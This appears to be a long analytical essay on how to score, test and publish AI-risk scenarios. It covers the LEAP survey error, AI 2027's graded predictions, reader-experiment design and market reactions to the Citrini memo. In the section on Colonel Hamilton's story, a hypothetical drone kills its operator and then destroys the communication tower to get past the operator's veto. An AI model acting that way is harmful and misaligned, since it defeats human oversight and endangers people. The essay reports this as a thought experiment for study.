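In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that the announcement had dropped the words about matching, and later that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote could have a 90% chance of winning.

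titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the numbers can be. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 13 to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Under the survey's scoring rule, the best answer is the average of those two numbers, weighted by their chances: 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people. That is 37% of the panel (titotal puts it at 35%), from somebody who believes 23%. Few people would do this sum halfway through a long survey, and one panellist admitted to having misread the question. Nobody can now tell which question the others were answering.

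The 23% is the average expert's guess at what share of colleagues will call the rapid scenario the closest of the three. An expert could give that answer and still be certain that the scenario won't come true as written.

In response to the criticism, the institute agreed to restore the words about matching. By early December 2025, it had changed both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, arguing that experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can still score the forecasts by counting their votes. Ezra Karger, who worked on the report, added that the criticism had no large effect on its results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings.

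Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress and that the survey offered nothing slower. One of the report's authors answered that "best matching" covers slower futures too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Their disagreement shows how much the survey's results depend on the options offered, since a fourth scenario would take votes from the other three without changing anyone's view of the future.

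titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each level of progress, then adding separate questions about the panel's votes that the institute can score. Someone comparing a parable with a long story could do much the same: ask for the probability of each core claim first, and if a closest match is still useful, offer "neither" as an answer.

### Scoring a scenario claim by claim

Once some time has passed, a judge can stop asking about whole stories:

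1. List the dated predictions in the text that somebody could check.
2. Write down the probability the writer gave each one. If there is none, ask the writer or an outside forecaster before the date arrives, since hindsight will spoil the numbers.
3. Score each claim by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect.
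4. Average the scores and compare the average with a simple baseline, such as always saying 50%, which scores 0.25.
5. Report the number of claims next to the average.

Here are two texts with invented numbers.

| | Text with 2 claims | Text with 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 90% and 70% | 80% for 20 claims, 60% for the other 20 |
| Came true | both | 16 of the 80% claims and 12 of the 60% claims |
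| Average score | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average if one more claim had failed | 0.25 or 0.45 | 0.205 or 0.215 |
| Chance of doing as well by tossing coins | 25% | under 1% |

Averaging removes the penalty for length, because the forty claims no longer all have to come true together. The short text has a much higher average, but it makes only two claims. If one had failed, it would have done no better than the baseline, and a quarter of people guessing by coin toss would have got both right. The longer text is therefore much better evidence that its writer knows something.

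A 50% baseline is too easy to beat when a text contains safe predictions. If the longer text added 20 claims at 99% and all came true, its average score would improve from 0.20 to 0.13, although the added claims provided no new information. The text should instead be compared with someone who forecasts the same claims by simply extending current trends, and who would also give the safe ones 99%. The result to report is how much better the text scores than that person.

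Parables mostly can't be scored this way. Xu's nine tales include a dataset named after 2035 and a massacre in 2100, but hardly anything that can be checked before then, and several of the morals are only that something "might" happen. As forecasts, the tales are neither accurate nor inaccurate. A judge should record "no claims" rather than favor a parable for having no wrong predictions.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

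*AI 2027* took that risk, and its writers have graded it twice. They couldn't apply the scoring rule above to most of the story because it rarely gives probabilities. The numbers for its key milestone, an AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineers, are in a supplement, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). The writers measured pace instead. A result of 100% means events are on the story's schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

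The first grading, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which is not the share of predictions that came true. The figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to stop them dominating. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%.

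Among the individual predictions:

- The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- It gave the leading company $18 billion in annualised revenue. OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- It had that company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there by October.
- It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The team thinks the real lead was two months at most.
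- It described AI agents that were impressive in theory and unreliable in practice, which the team judged broadly accurate.

The team also admits that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true at publication, so someone extrapolating existing trends would have got it right too.

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was comparatively accurate.

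In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of that rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions. The team thought the story's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but its account of mid-2026 was less so. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, and the team thought it would have heard if that had happened. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though the team suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

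METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the story. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers. The most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given this much acceleration by November a probability of under 4%. Their forecasts had drifted later than the story during 2025, and events then moved them earlier again.

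Outside graders disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the METR estimate consistent with the companies' reports and with visible progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the story's trajectory with the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, counting only tasks it gets right 80% of the time. By that measure, the story's figures are 111 times too long for OpenAI and 114 times for Google.

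In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that AI is the main cause, since the company has probably also given its researchers far more computing power for experiments. Some calculations rely on Slack polls in which staff used emoji to report working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. Researchers at OpenAI said they would give up about 40% of headcount to keep their AI models, which implies a speedup of roughly 1.3 times.

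"Five months ahead" and "more than 100 times too long" can both be right, because they measure different things at different companies. METR studied Anthropic, while Naam used hardly any Anthropic data because the company had released so little. *AI 2027* got the order of events largely right. Its predictions about coding and revenue have been the most accurate, and its political predictions have been less so. Its timing looks early or late depending on the measure.

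### What early accuracy says about the ending

A correct prediction about revenue in 2025 is weak evidence for extinction in 2030. Early events are evidence for a later catastrophe only if they were more likely in futures that end in catastrophe than in futures that don't. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate of catastrophe, and the early events had a 60% chance of happening in futures with a catastrophe and a 50% chance in futures without one. Seeing those events should raise the reader's estimate only to 23%. If the events had just a 20% chance of happening in futures without a catastrophe, the estimate should rise to 43%.

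*AI 2027* has two endings that share every event up to the committee's vote in late 2027, so readers cannot predict from earlier events which ending will follow.

The later steps need their own evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Tadepalli thinks the findings are no evidence for the second step, because an AI that is brilliant at AI research might still lack data from other fields. Neither step shows that the resulting system would be misaligned, or that people who noticed the misalignment would leave it running.

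Early accuracy still makes the writers' judgement more credible, and it counts against the technical plateau, the survival story in which the science proves too hard. If progress is as fast as they now think, people also have less time to solve alignment. So a reader should take the first half of the story more seriously than in 2025, but look for separate reasons to believe the second half.

### Coverage

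A scenario can score well on every claim and still have poor coverage, meaning that it leaves out most of the possible routes to a bad outcome. Because some routes are more likely than others, the most useful measure of coverage is the probability of a bad outcome by a route that the set of scenarios represents, divided by the probability of a bad outcome by any route.

Nobody knows those probabilities, and the result also depends on what counts as representing a route. Suppose, for illustration, that the route in *AI 2027* makes up 40% of the total risk and the routes in Xu's nine tales, including a very similar one in "Stealth Mode", make up 70%.

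| To count, a story must | Xu's nine tales | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| show the route | 70% | 40% |
| explain why each of the four safeguards fails | 0% | 40% |

The set of parables scores higher on the easier standard but scores zero on the harder one, because no tale of about a hundred words can explain four failures. The first row is more useful for deciding what to worry about, and the second for testing whether a particular worry holds up.

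Counting types of scenario is cruder but doesn't require inventing numbers. Xu's tales include sudden jumps, patient betrayals, wars between agents and disasters with obedient AI, while *AI 2027* has one catastrophe and one escape. But nine stories don't necessarily cover a wide range. None of Xu's is clearly caused by specification gaming, where an AI does what was literally specified rather than what was intended. This is one of only two technical causes in Kenton and colleagues' scheme. Two of the stories, "Steeper Curve" and "Hardware Convergence", are also very similar.

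A more systematic method is to list what could vary before writing. For *Advanced AI possible futures*, CFG started with 25 parameters that could shape how AI develops, then chose two to vary across its scenarios. This makes the scenarios differ on the chosen parameters but can miss everything else, perhaps including whether the AI is misaligned. Anyone adding to an existing set can fill in the classification table for its stories and write the next one for a gap. The new story would be about an AI whose developers rewarded the wrong thing if it were added to Xu's tales, or about a slow catastrophe that many interacting systems cause without planning it if it were added to *AI 2027*.

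## Testing a short scenario against a long one

Someone choosing between a parable and a detailed failure story for a particular audience could run an experiment to see which works better. Hardly anyone has compared the two formats directly, so even a small test would add new evidence.

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a test in which 100 participants, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four short texts about AI risk. They then rated how it had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). Three texts made an argument, and the fourth told a story about people gradually losing control of AI. The story averaged 1.88, and the arguments averaged between 1.24 and 1.52.

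Chance could easily explain those gaps (p = 0.18), and the design had flaws that a bigger sample would not have fixed. Nobody read an unrelated text, so we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern after reading anything. The answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less". The test used a single story, so a better result for it might not apply to stories in general. People also spent 4 minutes 11 seconds on the survey with the story and 1 minute 37 seconds on the one about experts' views, so the text about experts raised concern roughly twice as much per minute.

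### Separating length from detail

A parable and a detailed failure story differ in length, detail, realism and reading time. If the long story does better, the experimenter won't know which of these differences helped. To separate their effects, the experimenter can write extra versions with the same core claim but different combinations of these features, and give each version to a separate group of readers, called an arm.

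| Text | Detail | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parable | sparse | 500 words | 2 minutes |
| Parable | dense | 500 words | 2 minutes |
| Realistic story | sparse | 500 words | 2 minutes |
| Realistic story | dense | 500 words | 2 minutes |
| Realistic story | dense | 14,000 words | 1 hour |
| Plain argument for the same claim | – | 500 words | 2 minutes |
| Unrelated story | – | 500 words | 2 minutes |
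| Unrelated story | – | 14,000 words | 1 hour |

The first four arms are a sparse parable, a dense parable, a sparse realistic story and a dense realistic story, all the same length. The sparse parable might be about an innkeeper, while the dense one gives the innkeeper's name, the valley, the year and the price of honey. Comparing the sparse texts with the dense ones shows the effect of detail, and comparing the parables with the realistic stories shows the effect of realism. The experimenter can also see whether detail helps a realistic story but spoils a parable, which seems quite possible.

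Length is harder to isolate because a 14,000-word story with no more events than a 500-word one would be mostly padding. Comparing the two dense realistic stories therefore shows the combined effect of length and everything a writer does with the extra words. The test has no 14,000-word parable because a story that long would no longer be a parable.

The plain argument shows whether the claim needed a story. The unrelated texts show how people answer when they have read nothing about AI. There have to be two, because an hour of reading tires people and gives them time to guess what the researcher hopes to find. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly gave their control group the same writing program with an unrelated topic.

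Running eight arms is expensive, so a commissioner who only wants to know which format to pay for can keep just the sparse parable, the long story and the two unrelated texts. This compares the formats fairly as people publish them, but it can't show why one did better than the other.

### Why one story per format proves little

If *AI 2027* beat "Stealth Mode" in a large, careful experiment, the result would apply only to those two texts. Another parable might have beaten *AI 2027*.

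Researchers often treat their participants as a sample of people but forget that their pictures, words or stories are a sample too. The psychologist Herbert Clark warned in 1973 that researchers were testing a few words and drawing conclusions about language in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the mistake still widespread four decades later.

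*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) gives an example from research on child witnesses. Some studies found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, some found the reverse, and others found no difference. Most had compared one particular child with one particular adult, filmed reading the same script. When Wells and two colleagues instead filmed 42 witnesses, 14 in each of three age groups, credibility varied far more within an age group than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

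Testing a famous example of each format doesn't show how typical examples compare. Wells and Windschitl imagine someone comparing rock with classical music by using the Rolling Stones and Beethoven, who are each closer to the ideal of their category than to the average. *AI 2027* and the paperclip maximiser are also exceptional, and someone commissioning a new scenario will probably get a more ordinary one. Naming the texts in the results makes this problem easier to see, because readers are less likely to generalise from "*AI 2027* beat 'Stealth Mode'" than from "long stories beat parables".

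The size of the problem depends on how much stories of the same format differ in their effects. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale where readers' own answers have a standard deviation of 1. With k stories per format, the choice of stories alone gives the difference between formats a standard error of

0.15 × √(2 ÷ k)

The standard error from variation between stories is about 0.21 with one story per format and about 0.07 with ten. If the true advantage of one format is 0.2, an experiment with one story per format can't reliably detect it, however many people take part.

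If the experimenter ignores the variation between stories, adding readers makes a false result more likely. Suppose two formats are equally good on average. With one story per format and 390 readers per story, the usual test will show a significant difference about 53% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 1,570 readers per story, the rate rises to about 75%. This happens because the two stories differ even though the formats don't, and a larger sample is more likely to detect that difference. In simulated experiments with words, Forster and Dickinson found that false positives could reach at least ten times the intended rate (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*).

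When a test uses several stories in each format, the analysis has to account for differences among the stories. The simplest way is to average the answers for each story, then compare the ten averages for short scenarios with the ten for long ones. A mixed model, which estimates the variation among readers and among stories together, is a more flexible way to do this.

None of this applies to an editor deciding which of two finished drafts to print. The editor only needs to compare those two texts, so one story per format is enough.

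### How many readers and how many stories

An experimenter has to decide in advance how small an effect is worth finding. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to tell a story at all. The better option typically had an advantage of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. For most choices, results varied enough that a new study could plausibly find the usually worse option more persuasive.

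Two messages may both work well even when the difference between them is small, as O'Keefe and Hoeken stress. But because the difference is small, a test of formats should be able to detect a difference of 0.2.

The standard formula for the number of readers per arm, with effect size d, is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real). This gives about 390 readers per arm for an effect of 0.2 and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1, because halving the effect quadruples the number of readers needed.

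The formula assumes that every story in a format works equally well. With the variation of 0.15 from before, and each person reading one story, the requirements look quite different:

| Stories per format | Readers per format, effect of 0.2 | Readers per format, effect of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| variation between stories ignored | 390 | 1,570 |
| 40 | 520 | about 17,000 |
| 20 | 770 | no number is enough |
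| 10 | power only just reaches 80%, with unlimited readers | no number is enough |

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that when a test uses few stories, adding readers raises statistical power only up to a ceiling, which can be well below 100%. Recruiting more participants therefore can't make up for every weak design, though many researchers assume it can.

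Writing 40 detailed failure stories for an experiment is impractical, but pairing the formats reduces the number needed. The writer picks ten mechanisms and tells each one twice, as a parable and as a detailed story. Some mechanisms are more frightening than others, but this affects both formats equally, so only the differences within pairs add noise. If the effects of the two versions have a correlation of 0.75 across mechanisms, the standard error from story choice falls from 0.07 to about 0.03, and around 690 readers per format are enough to detect an effect of 0.2.

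The 0.75 and the 0.15 are guesses, because nobody has measured either for AI scenarios. A pilot with a few pairs would give rough estimates of both. Pairing also keeps the core claim the same in both formats, so a long story can't do better just because its subject is more alarming.

Paying 690 people $12 each to read for an hour costs about $8,300, and an hour-long control group of the same size costs another $8,300. Commissioning the ten long stories would probably cost much more than paying the readers. A commissioner who can't afford them could test 3,000-word versions, as long as nobody presents the result as a finding about 14,000-word stories.

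### What to ask, and when

The formats may do well at different things, so one question about concern isn't enough.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the moral | people write down what the text was meant to show | scorers give credit for remembering the plot |
| Application to a new case | people read about a company's plan and suggest what might go wrong | mentioning the story gives them a hint |
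| Concern | people rate their worry from 0 to 100 | the question itself reminds them to worry |
| Stated probability | people count bad outcomes among 100 possible futures | small changes of wording move the answers |
| Policy support | people judge a specific rule with its cost attached | almost everyone likes a rule that costs nothing |
| Action | people decide whether to give away part of a real bonus | good intentions are free, so a promise shows little |

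An open question can avoid the problem with concern. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Around 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. Nobody had suggested AI to them, so their answers reflect what was already on their minds. The same question would be a good test of whether a story had stayed in readers' minds if researchers asked it a month after the reading and before any other question about AI.

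The experimenter needs to measure every outcome right after participants read the scenario and again after a delay, preferably of at least a month. Recalling a story makes it easier to recall again, so people who answer twice will remember more than ordinary readers would. To avoid this, the experimenter can survey half of the participants in each arm only after the delay. People often fail to apply a story to a new problem unless something reminds them of it, so the later survey should look unrelated to the first.

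Six outcomes at two times make 12 comparisons. If the formats didn't differ and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The experimenter should therefore choose one main outcome and publish that choice before collecting data, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did with their hypotheses. The obvious choice for a parable is application to a new case, and for a story commissioned to support a law, it is support for that law.

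### What AI Impacts learned about asking for a probability

AI Impacts ran into serious problems with these questions when it tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans, in four rounds. People first estimated how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of 11 arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

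In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, although many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. Each argument came with a list of counterarguments. When AI Impacts removed these, estimates rose on average. In the main round, with about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. The rounds involved different people, so the counterarguments are the most likely explanation for the reversal, but not a certain one. The rise itself is also uncertain, because about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 17.

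The way people entered their answers also mattered. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users were more likely to raise their estimates and also more likely to lower them, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who saw buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything, which may be because choices such as "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more normal. An experimenter who used sliders for the parable and buttons for the long story could therefore find a difference even if both had the same effect on readers.

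AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. It had the same introduction as the others, about AI threatening humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, but third from top for how compelling people found it. One reader of the results pointed out that it is a good argument about music, so people may have rated it honestly. In that case the question was flawed, because it didn't specify what the argument was supposed to be compelling evidence for. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

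The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates. It suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, while participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so many people had good reason to lower theirs. A scenario that mentions a probability could have the same effect, so the experimenter needs to know readers' initial estimates.

Wording had a still larger effect in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a long-run forecasting tournament, which *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced in 2023. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". Their median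 answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The follow-up changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, so we can't tell which caused the drop. A member of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the drop had surprised them, and guessed that the tournament's own forecasters would have been less affected by the changes. Wording can affect experts too, though. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for AI matching people at all tasks, but 2116 for AI fully automating human labour. Some of that gap may be sensible, because people can disagree about whether the two questions mean the same thing.

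A test of formats depends on the difference between arms, which may be reliable even if the individual numbers mean little. The experimenter can check by giving half of each arm the percentage question and the other half the "1 in X" question. If the long story does better than the short one on one question and worse on the other, neither result is good evidence about the formats.

Averages can also mislead. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows AI experts' estimates of extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In a group of 100 people, one person who moves from 10% to 20% raises the average by 0.1 percentage points. Another who moves from one in a billion to one in a million has raised their estimate a thousandfold, but the average doesn't noticeably change. Reporting the median, or analysing the answers on a logarithmic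 scale, stops a few high answers from deciding the result.

### Counting the readers who stop

Paid participants usually finish what a researcher gives them, while ordinary readers close the tab. An experiment that ignores this will flatter the long story. The procedure needs four rules:

1. Assign each person a text at random before they know how long it is.
2. Let people stop whenever they like, and pay them the same amount if they do.
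3. Record how far each person got.
4. Ask everybody the same questions, including those who gave up after a page.

These invented figures show how the results might look. Gains are in points on a 100-point scale of concern, compared with people who read an unrelated text of the same length.

| | Two-minute parable | One-hour story |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readers who finish | 900 | 250 |
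| Average time before stopping, for the rest | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Gain for those who stop | 0 | 1 |
| **Gain per reader who finishes** | 3 | 10 |
| **Gain per reader who starts** | 2.7 | 3.25 |
| **Gain per minute of reading** | 1.4 | 0.14 |

The long story raises concern much more than the parable among readers who finish, slightly more among all who start, and only a tenth as much per minute of reading. Which figure to use depends on the audience. For officials at a briefing who have to read the whole document, the gain per finisher is the better guide. For a story on a public website, the gain per starter is more useful, and the long story would lose its lead there if fewer than about 19% of its readers finished. The gain per minute matters when attention is scarce, as in a newsletter with room for several items. However, reading 30 parables in an hour would raise concern by less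 than 90 points, since the later ones would surely add less.

The gain per person who starts reading still leaves out people who see the link and don't click. If twice as many people start the parable as start the long story, the parable can produce a larger gain per person who sees the link, even if its gain per person who starts reading is smaller.

The gain per finisher is also the hardest to measure. People who spend an hour on a story about AI risk were probably more worried than average to begin with. If the 250 finishers started 8 points above the average for all 1,000 starters, comparing them with the whole control group would show a gain of 18 instead of the true 10. Dividing the gain per starter by the share who finish avoids that comparison but gives 13, because it counts the gains of people who stopped early as finishers' gains. The gain per starter needs no such correction because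 chance alone decided who started which text, so it is the safest headline figure.

More people will drop out before the delayed survey, and at different rates in different groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, one commenter noted, 19% of the forecasters with strong track records dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts. Statistical software can analyse the people who remain, but Judd and colleagues call it "a highly dubious assumption" that such losses are random.

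Suppose 400 people start each text. A month later, 320 parable readers answer a follow-up survey, and half of them can apply the lesson. Only 200 readers of the long story answer, and 60% of them can. The long story does better among people who answered, but if nobody who failed to answer could apply the lesson, the parable does better, with 40% of its starting readers against 30%. The experimenter should report both calculations and pay enough for the follow-up survey that most people answer it.

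### Cheaper methods

A forced-choice ranking, such as the Seismic Foundation's test of one-line messages, can sort many openings or titles in a day. It shows which ones people prefer side by side, but not whether the winner changes anyone's mind. It also doesn't suit long scenarios, because people can't reasonably rank four stories in one sitting if each takes an hour to read. A commissioner could use a ranking to choose ten mechanisms out of thirty before paying anyone to write them up.

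Focus groups are good for finding misunderstandings. If three people out of eight think the innkeeper story is about bad instructions, the writer can see that people are misreading it without any statistics. But focus groups can't measure the size of an effect, because members hear one another and a confident speaker can sway the others. Changing several things between groups, as Engagious did, is a sensible way to improve a script, but it doesn't show which changes helped.

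Simulated readers are language models that an experimenter instructs to answer as a nurse or a retired engineer might. They can read 20 drafts in minutes and point out an unexplained step or a moral that could mean two things. But a model doesn't get bored on page nine or forget the plot over a month, and a test of length mainly has to measure boredom and forgetting. It has probably also read *AI 2027* and much of the commentary on it, so it can't stand in for a newcomer. An experimenter who wants to use simulated readers for more than editing should first have them predict the results of a test on real people, and record the predictions before the results arrive.

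## Publishing, labelling and correcting a scenario

Test readers get the whole text, in order, from somebody who can answer questions. After publication, many people come across a scenario through a screenshot, a headline or a colleague's summary, which may leave out the writer's note about what kind of text it is. This happened in different ways to one short story and three long ones. Those four cases are famous partly for what went wrong, so they can't be used to judge which format misleads more often, and nobody has compared how often readers misread parables and detailed failure stories.

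### A thought experiment reported as a test

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about an AI-controlled drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human operator giving the final permission. In the story, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator when the operator said no. As PolitiFact recounts, the trainers then taught it not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

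This is a very good parable because it is short and its second step carries the moral that forbidding one harmful shortcut leaves the others open. But Hamilton described it as something that had happened, and the Society's published summary called it a "simulated test". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces how a screenshot of that summary spread on Twitter. By 1 June, the radio station 98.7 The River was repeating the story on its website as an "incident", in *It Looks Like the Machines Are Already Taking Over* (2023). In the station's version, the drone attacks the operator and then the tower with no retraining in between, so the moral is lost but the false claim that this happened remains.

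In a notice added on 2 June, the Society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. This partly defends the story, because the mechanism is as plausible as it was before the correction and a thought experiment can teach it. But people who shared the story thought it was evidence that a system had behaved this way, as a real simulation would have been.

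Some corrections worked better than others. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a new headline and an update at the top, but its web address still describes a drone killing its simulated operator. The programmer Simon Willison, who had quoted the summary on a blog, put the update directly under the quotation so readers see both (Willison, 2023).

Unlike the innkeeper parable, Hamilton's story could be mistaken for news because it had a serving officer, a job title and a military task. Like the Atlanta bomb scenario, it is short and full of realistic detail. A writer of this kind of scenario should label it as hypothetical within the story, for example by starting with "Imagine a drone that...", because a screenshot of the story won't include a note elsewhere on the page.

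### The year in the title

*AI 2027* was accurately labelled from the start, but its title led some readers to take 2027 as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level general AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 48% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that this year is wrong, and the median is 2029. The note is clear, dated and near the top of the page, but people who know only the title won't see it.

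The scenario has spread widely. Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, notes that Vice President Vance says he has read the scenario. Videos reach people who may never open the text. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many videos warning about AI were going viral and that safety groups were signing up content creators. It also reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, a caveat that a short video can easily leave out.

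People who write about scenarios professionally also leave out details when they summarise them. Pearl summarises *AI 2027* as a story in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity, but that happens in only one of its two endings.

### Did a story sink share prices?

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a little-known firm, Citrini Research, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The 7,000-word piece (Small, 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*) is written as a memo from June 2028, when AI has put masses of white-collar workers out of work, consumers have stopped spending and software companies are defaulting on their loans. Its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, has a plain disclaimer: "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." According to *The Ghost GDP Threat*, the memo got more than 22 million views.

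On Monday share prices fell. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the story the "primary reason" for the fall. But the Associated Press report on the same day's trading, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), did not mention it. Bloomberg's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, by Vlastelica and Ford, listed it as one of three triggers, along with a blog post by Anthropic and a warning from the investor and author Nassim Taleb. The table combines the two agencies' figures.

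| Share or index | Fall on 23 February | Explanation reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | at least 6% | in the story, cheap AI-built rivals displace it |
| American Express | at least 6% | in the story, AI agents avoid card fees |
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's post on updating COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | an Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
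| United Airlines | 5.2% | a snowstorm |
| Novo Nordisk (US-traded) | 16.4% | a disappointing drug trial |
| S&P 500 | 1% | higher tariffs and fear of AI |

The fall in the whole market is poor evidence of the story's effect. President Trump had announced higher tariffs on the Saturday, and stocks were briefly up on Monday morning, although the story had been out since Sunday. The S&P 500 had also fallen by more, 1.6%, on 12 February, when investors were already selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that earlier fall nine days before the Citrini story appeared.

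The case is stronger for companies such as DoorDash. Economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They estimate how the share usually moves with its industry and the market, use that to predict its return on the day, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. If DoorDash normally moves as much as the market, the predicted return for that Monday was −1% and the unexplained fall was at least 5 percentage points.

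That figure is too high if Taleb's warning or the general anxiety also lowered DoorDash's share price. It is too low if the story also lowered the whole market, because the method then counts part of the story's effect as ordinary market movement. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain that this problem is especially likely with AI news because one announcement can change the prospects of several industries. They suggest leaving affected companies out of the benchmark and looking at price movements within the day. It would also help to compare companies that Citrini named with similar ones it didn't.

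The story probably lowered the share prices of some companies it named, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. The day's 1% fall can't be attributed to the story. Pearl nevertheless writes that it "caused stocks to dip", and that simple version will probably persist.

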